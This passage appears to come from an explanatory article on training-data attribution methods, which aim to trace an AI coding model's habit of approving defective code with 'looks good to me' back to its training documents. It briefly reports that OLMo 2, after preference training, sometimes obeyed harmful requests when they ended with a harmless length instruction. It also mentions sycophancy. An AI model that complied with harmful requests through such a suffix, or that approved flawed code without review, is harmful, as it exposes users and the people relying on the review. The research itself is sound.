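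An exact match is most informative when the passage is long and unusual. If a model kept writing "I realize that I do not need to modify this file", and a search found that sentence in thousands of simulated agent runs but nowhere else, the source would be fairly clear. A search for "looks good to me" would return a huge number of threads, with no reason to prefer any of them as the source. It would also miss approvals worded differently, such as "ship it", and approvals in which the reviewer wrote nothing.

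Text search is more useful for measuring how common a habit is in the training text, which researchers need to know to test frequency imitation.

Provenance search is designed for code that someone has altered slightly. Gurioli and colleagues first use a small model to turn code into a list of numbers and retrieve the 100 snippets with the most similar lists. They then rank those 100 with Winnowing, an older method for detecting plagiarism. Winnowing strips out comments and spacing, converts every run of five characters into a number called a hash, and keeps the smallest of every four consecutive hashes. Two programs that share many of these hashes probably share text.

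The researchers tested this on 100,000 snippets from StarCoder2's training data, after randomly renaming some variables in each query. The combined method was about as accurate as Winnowing alone with queries of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% more accurate with queries of 60 tokens or more. They state that a match doesn't prove the model memorised the snippet. They excluded restructured code because it could be a reworking of one source or a generalisation from many, so there would be no single right answer.

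Most working habits have the same problem. For example, no single thread teaches a model to approve code quickly. This tool would also miss some habits because its second stage removes comments. A comment such as "TODO: handle time zones" would not affect the final ranking.

### Membership inference

If the training text is secret, a researcher can still try to work out whether it contained a particular document. The usual starting point is that a model finds text it has trained on more predictable. The basic score for a document $x$ of $N$ tokens is its average log probability:

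$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A score above a threshold suggests that the document was in the training text. Other versions of the test adjust for how hard the text is to predict in general, for instance by comparing two models.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, tested nine methods for detecting whether a function was in a code model's training data. They tested eight models on 9,600 functions, half from corpora used to train some of the models and half from code written after all the models were released. On the Python functions, eight of the nine methods had average AUCs between 0.51 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Renaming the variables in the older functions lowered most scores further.

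The exception was ReCaLL, with an AUC of 0.796. It measures how much a function's probability changes when code the model hasn't seen comes before it. That code and all the functions the models supposedly hadn't seen dated from 2024 or later, so ReCaLL's score may partly reflect the difference between new and old code.

The basic score may have the same weakness. It did best on the two CodeLlama models, at about 0.65, even though public documents don't show that CodeLlama was trained on either corpus. CodeLlama may well have been trained on much of the same public code, but a test that only detected older code would produce the same result.

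Even ReCaLL would make many mistakes in a realistic search. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen functions, it caught 28% of the seen ones. If the same rates held for 10,000 review threads, of which 100 had been in the training text, it would correctly flag 28 threads and wrongly flag 495.

Even a perfect test of whether a model had trained on a thread would leave open the main question of whether the thread affected how the model reviews code. For most popular public projects, training on the thread is a reasonable guess even without a test.

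### Influence functions

Influence functions try to estimate that effect without retraining. Imagine giving one training document $z$ slightly more weight and then training the model again until its average loss is as low as possible. The formula predicts how much some measure of behaviour, $f$, would change per unit of added weight:

$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

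In the review example, $f$ could be the log probability that the model writes "looks good to me" about a defective change. The *gradient* $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$ lists how $f$ responds to a small increase in each of the model's parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ does the same for the loss on the document $z$. The formula begins with a minus sign because training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against the gradient of the loss.

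$H_\theta$ is the *Hessian*, a table of how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters change. Where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the training text tightly constrains a parameter, so one document can't move it far. Multiplying by the inverse, $H_\theta^{-1}$, reduces the predicted movement accordingly.

A model with only two parameters shows the calculation. Let the gradient of $f$ be $(1, 1)$, let the gradient of the loss on $z$ be $(-2, -1)$, and let the curvature be 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. Then

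$$I_f(z) = -\left(\frac{1 \times (-2)}{4} + \frac{1 \times (-1)}{1}\right) = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.$$

The score is positive, so more weight on $z$ should make the quick approval more likely. Without the curvature, the first parameter would appear to matter twice as much as the second, when it actually matters half as much. Removing $z$ from a set of $N$ documents should change $f$ by about $-1.5/N$, which is tiny for any large corpus. (Some papers define $f$ as the loss on the model's answer instead of its log probability, and the signs then reverse.)

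A model with a billion parameters would have a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so nobody can compute it directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to large language models using EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian with much smaller matrices. Later researchers also use EK-FAC. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the change in the documents' weight is very small, and neither is true when someone removes thousands of documents from a real training run.

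### Influence scores in a code model

Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, avoid computing the Hessian by training a saved copy of a model for one step on a single document. They then record how much the model's loss on a set of programming answers falls. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from StarCoderData, then used it to score another 20,000 files in ten languages. Continuing the training on the higher-scoring half generally gave better results on programming tasks than continuing on the lower-scoring half.

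The files' scores depended heavily on when in training the researchers measured them. The correlation was 0.56 between scores from the copies of the model saved after 20 and 40 billion tokens, and 0.26 between those from 20 and 100 billion. Scores were more stable later in training, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 and 100 billion tokens. A ranking from one point in training can therefore miss documents that mattered earlier.

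Which files helped also depended on the task. Files that helped with DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, tended to hurt with the HumanEval problems, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.38 for the three languages tested. Even between different sets of Python problems, the scores showed no notable correlation. The documents behind good code may therefore not be the ones behind good commit messages or careful reviews.

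The researchers measured only loss on programming answers, so their results don't cover any working habit. They also found that smaller models predicted the influence scores poorly, so anyone tracing a habit by this method couldn't easily save money by computing influence on a small model and applying the ranking to a large one.

### Shared words and shared behaviour

A document may score highly because it uses the same words as the query, even if it doesn't teach the same behaviour. For example, the review "This looks good to me, but it crashes on events with no end time" shares words with a quick approval but reports a bug.

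*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found such a bias. In one, BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did as well as influence-based methods or better at finding the source of a fact. Shared wording helps to find the source of a fact because a document that states the fact will usually name the same people and places, but it is a poor guide to the source of a habit that people express in many ways.

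In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined how far 12 methods agree. The methods belong to four families, which rank documents by gradients, by the model's internal states, by similarity according to a separate model, or by shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each, including one of coding problems, and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents per model and dataset.

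One test took two documents at random and used one method's scores to predict which of them another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it passed 65% only between shared words and the separate models' similarity scores. The researchers also read some of the top-ranked documents and found that BM25 often picked examples with the same prompt template, whatever the task.

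Low agreement between families of methods means that a claim such as "review threads caused this habit" could depend on the choice of method, but it doesn't show which family is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick the method that supports a conclusion they already hold. A researcher can guard against this by choosing methods in advance and reporting results from at least two families.

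### Tracing a direction instead of a sentence

Researchers can reduce the dependence on wording by using many examples instead of one. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can average the activations over many quick approvals with different wordings, then subtract the average over reviews that discuss the code. The result is a direction, $v$, that should represent approving without comment more than any one phrase.

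Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, uses this direction in the influence formula by measuring behaviour as $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the model's activations on a text $x$. The score therefore predicts how a training document changes the strength of the direction rather than the probability of certain words. Computing the scores took about as long as with ordinary influence functions, roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 training examples. A much rougher version, which only measures how strongly each document activates the direction, took 57 seconds.

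Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, use a related method for direct preference optimisation, where each training example has a preferred response and a rejected one. Let $\bar a(p, r)$ be the average activations over a response $r$ to a prompt $p$. They compute one difference for the habit and one for each training example $d$:

$$v_{\text{habit}} = \bar a(p, r_{\text{after}}) - \bar a(p, r_{\text{before}}), \qquad v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^{-})$$

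Here $r_{\text{before}}$ and $r_{\text{after}}$ are the model's responses before and after this stage of training, and $r_d^{+}$ and $r_d^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected responses. All activations come from the model before this stage. An example scores highly if the two differences point the same way, as measured by cosine similarity.

One tracing method was applied to OLMo 2, whose developers have published its preference data. After preference training, the model sometimes obeyed harmful requests it otherwise refused if they ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Ranking all 378,341 training pairs with this method cost about \$30 in computing time, compared with \$320 for a gradient method and \$500 for asking a language model to judge each pair.

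Researchers can also use the method to look for habits that nobody has named in advance. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped prompts and training pairs by similarity, they found that this stage had taught the model to put section titles in bold and to answer short greetings at greater length. These habits resemble the long, heavily formatted pull request descriptions discussed earlier. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses from those of 20 language models, so the source in this case was other models' writing and GPT-4o's choices. The researchers retrained only for the harmful habit, so the explanation for the stylistic ones is untested.

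In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small number of harmful examples into ordinary training data, fine-tuned three models, and tried to recover those examples from the models' harmful answers. On average, at least 99% of the ten top-ranked documents were harmful, compared with under 4% for classic influence functions. Their method compares the model's state at the end of the prompt and the direction in which training would push the start of the response. It can also score individual words in a document.

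That test was easier than tracing a real habit. The planted examples were all of one kind and very different from the rest, so a program that just looked for harmful text might also have found many of them. Ordinary review threads mix quick approvals with careful comments, often by the same person.

### Removing or rewriting the flagged documents

Xiao and Aranguri changed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the training. The rate of harmful responses fell from between 7% and 8% to 2.9% when they removed the pairs, and to 1.7% when they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Removal is the better test of where the habit came from, because swapping also teaches the model the opposite behaviour and could lower the rate even if the original pairs had contributed little.

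Kowal and colleagues also tested removal by fine-tuning models on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, including one of insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and training again clearly reduced the unwanted trait in every case, and Concept Influence did best in the main comparison. The examples that cause a habit won't make up half of a corpus of pull requests, as they did in these datasets.

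Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with removal in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the examples from a fine-tuning set, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses. Their main test was whether four models would decline to answer questions with no known answer. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, more than rewriting random examples did.

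They repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behaviour. The selected examples are those that should encourage refusal, based on their influence scores. The model scored 0.841 when trained on the unchanged data.

| Change to the examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
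|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that encourage refusal lowered the score, though it should have raised it. Deleting those examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones did. Rewriting them to comply had a much larger effect than rewriting random examples. But on another set of harmful requests, the two kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect, with scores of 0.334 and 0.346, so selecting examples didn't always help.

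For tracing habits, the weak results from deleting documents matter more than the strong results from rewriting them. If someone replaced "looks good to me" with a careful review in thousands of threads, a model trained on the new version might well review more carefully. That would show that review threads are a good place to teach careful review, but not that the old threads had taught the model to approve quickly.

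Documents may have contributed to a habit even if deleting them doesn't remove it, because the model can learn the same habit from other documents if many of them teach it. This may partly explain why Xiao and Aranguri succeeded where Luo and colleagues didn't, since pairs that reward obeying a harmful request are probably rare enough for a filter to remove most of them. The two experiments also differed in the kind of training, the method of selection and the share of data removed.

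### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own attempts, and each one affects the model only through its score. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods can find the attempts that taught a model a new response. The test software, BehaviorTrace, plants a response whose cause is known.

Nautiyal first showed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ten examples of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, about half of the model's attempts could receive a bonus for containing "QZXBT". A good tracing method should rank the attempts that received the bonus above the rest.

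Nautiyal found that ranking attempts by the size of their gradients alone, without specifying which response to look for, worked as well as the standard methods. About 9% of all attempts had received the bonus. Among the highest-ranked attempts, the share was 38% to 42% with the standard methods and 39% to 42% with gradient size alone, or 4.2 to 4.5 times chance.

The training method explains why. The model writes several attempts at each prompt, and the training adjusts each attempt's score $r_i$ by the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

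$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If all four attempts in a group score 0, the group adds nothing to the gradient. If one scores 8 and the others 0, the adjusted scores are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. These would be the same if the first had scored 1 instead of 8. A large gradient therefore mostly shows that some groups had unequal scores, and the bonus had made them unequal. The methods found the steps in which the model was learning something, but within those steps, every method was within three percentage points of chance at identifying the attempts that taught it to write "QZXBT".

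Part of that failure was unavoidable, because the program had stored only one combined gradient for each step. Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each attempt in a new set, but the results were unstable. For one model, the best-known type of score separated attempts that contained the response from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.624. With new attempts from the same saved model, the AUC was 0.526, which could be chance. The strength of the habit also varied across three training runs with identical settings, which produced the response on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

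Retraining gave clearer evidence. In a similar earlier setup, leaving out the attempts that had received the bonus lowered the rate of the response by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of other attempts did not change the rate.

This was a small model with a single planted word, so larger experiments may give better results. The gradient of the planted word itself did match a target built from real responses in all three runs. But even better methods would leave a further difficulty with working habits. If a grader rewards quick approvals, perfect attribution would point to attempts the model wrote itself. The researcher would still have to ask why the model first wrote "looks good to me", and the answer might be in the pretraining text, the demonstrations or the prompt.

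### A hypothetical case of quick approvals

Suppose a company has trained a model on an open corpus, and the model approves 7% of defective changes with only "looks good to me". A researcher computes an influence score for every document. Review threads make up 5% of the tokens in the corpus but 40% of the 1,000 most influential documents. Their over-representation, or *enrichment*, is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.05} = 8.$$

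The eightfold enrichment may be too high because the calculation compares a share of documents with a share of tokens. If the average review thread is a quarter as long as the average for other documents, threads make up 17% of all documents, and the enrichment is only 2.3-fold. Copies can also inflate the figure. If 200 of the 400 flagged threads contain the same automatic message from one project, the researcher has found a single influential template and shouldn't count those threads as separate pieces of evidence.

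**Paraphrased queries.** The researcher should repeat the ranking for "ship it", "no concerns from my side" and other short approvals that the model writes. If the share of review threads drops from 40% to around the 17% expected by chance, the first result was mostly due to the original phrase. Changing the query's layout is also worthwhile, because a query formatted like a GitHub page may rank any similarly formatted document higher.

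**Control habits.** Next, the researcher should run the same analysis for a review that objects to the same change. If review threads again make up 40% of the top documents, the method has found text that resembles code review, whether or not it teaches leniency. The researcher can also count the quick approvals among the flagged threads. If 30% of all threads in the corpus are quick approvals, about 120 of the 400 flagged threads should be quick approvals by chance. Finding 300 would suggest a link with the habit itself. Ranking documents by gradient size alone, as in BehaviorTrace, would show how much of the enrichment is unrelated to the query.

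**Earlier checkpoints.** The company's saved copies of the model can show when the habit appeared. If the model already approved 7% of defective changes before mid-training on pull requests, that stage didn't introduce the habit. A rise from 2% to 7% during mid-training would be consistent with pull requests causing it, but agentic traces or anything else in the same training mix could also have caused it. Influence scores should also be computed at several checkpoints, because they changed so much between checkpoints of Xing and colleagues' model.

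**Retraining.** Removing the 400 flagged threads from a corpus with a million threads would probably change nothing, even if review threads were the only cause of the habit. The researcher would have to remove far more, such as the 100,000 highest-ranked threads, and compare the result with removing 100,000 random threads of similar length. Other text should replace the removed threads, and each version of the corpus needs several training runs, as in the matched experiments described earlier. This table uses invented approval rates to show what the results could mean.

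| Threads removed | The ranking found the cause | Threads matter, but the ranking adds nothing | The habit comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 100,000 highest-ranked | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| 100,000 at random | 6.5% | 6% | 7% |
| All | 2% | 2% | 7% |

Without the last row, the researcher could easily misread a habit that is spread thinly over the whole corpus. Nautiyal reports that Blank and colleagues found sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, so widely spread through a set of preference data that filtering by a method like Xiao and Aranguri's would have meant removing much of the data. Quick approvals could be similarly widespread, since they occur in almost every large project.

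Agents may have written some of the reviews in a recent corpus, so even a clear result in the second column would not show that the model learned to approve quickly from people.

### Who can run these tests

Outsiders can't use most of these methods on the models behind Claude Code and Codex because they have neither the parameters nor the training text. That leaves membership inference, which works only if the company reveals the probabilities its model assigns to a document. Xiao and Aranguri write that they chose OLMo 2 because the OLMo family is the only recent and competitive one whose developers release the post-training data, the software and the intermediate checkpoints.

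Researchers can use such a model as a stand-in for a commercial agent. If removing review threads from an Olmo model's training data made it a stricter reviewer, that would show that review threads can cause quick approvals in a model of that size and kind. Whether they did so in a commercial agent would still depend on that agent's data, later training and product instructions.

Anthropic and OpenAI could run all the checks on their own models. They could keep the training text private, because others could judge the claim from the share of review threads in the corpus, the enrichment for each query and the approval rates after retraining.
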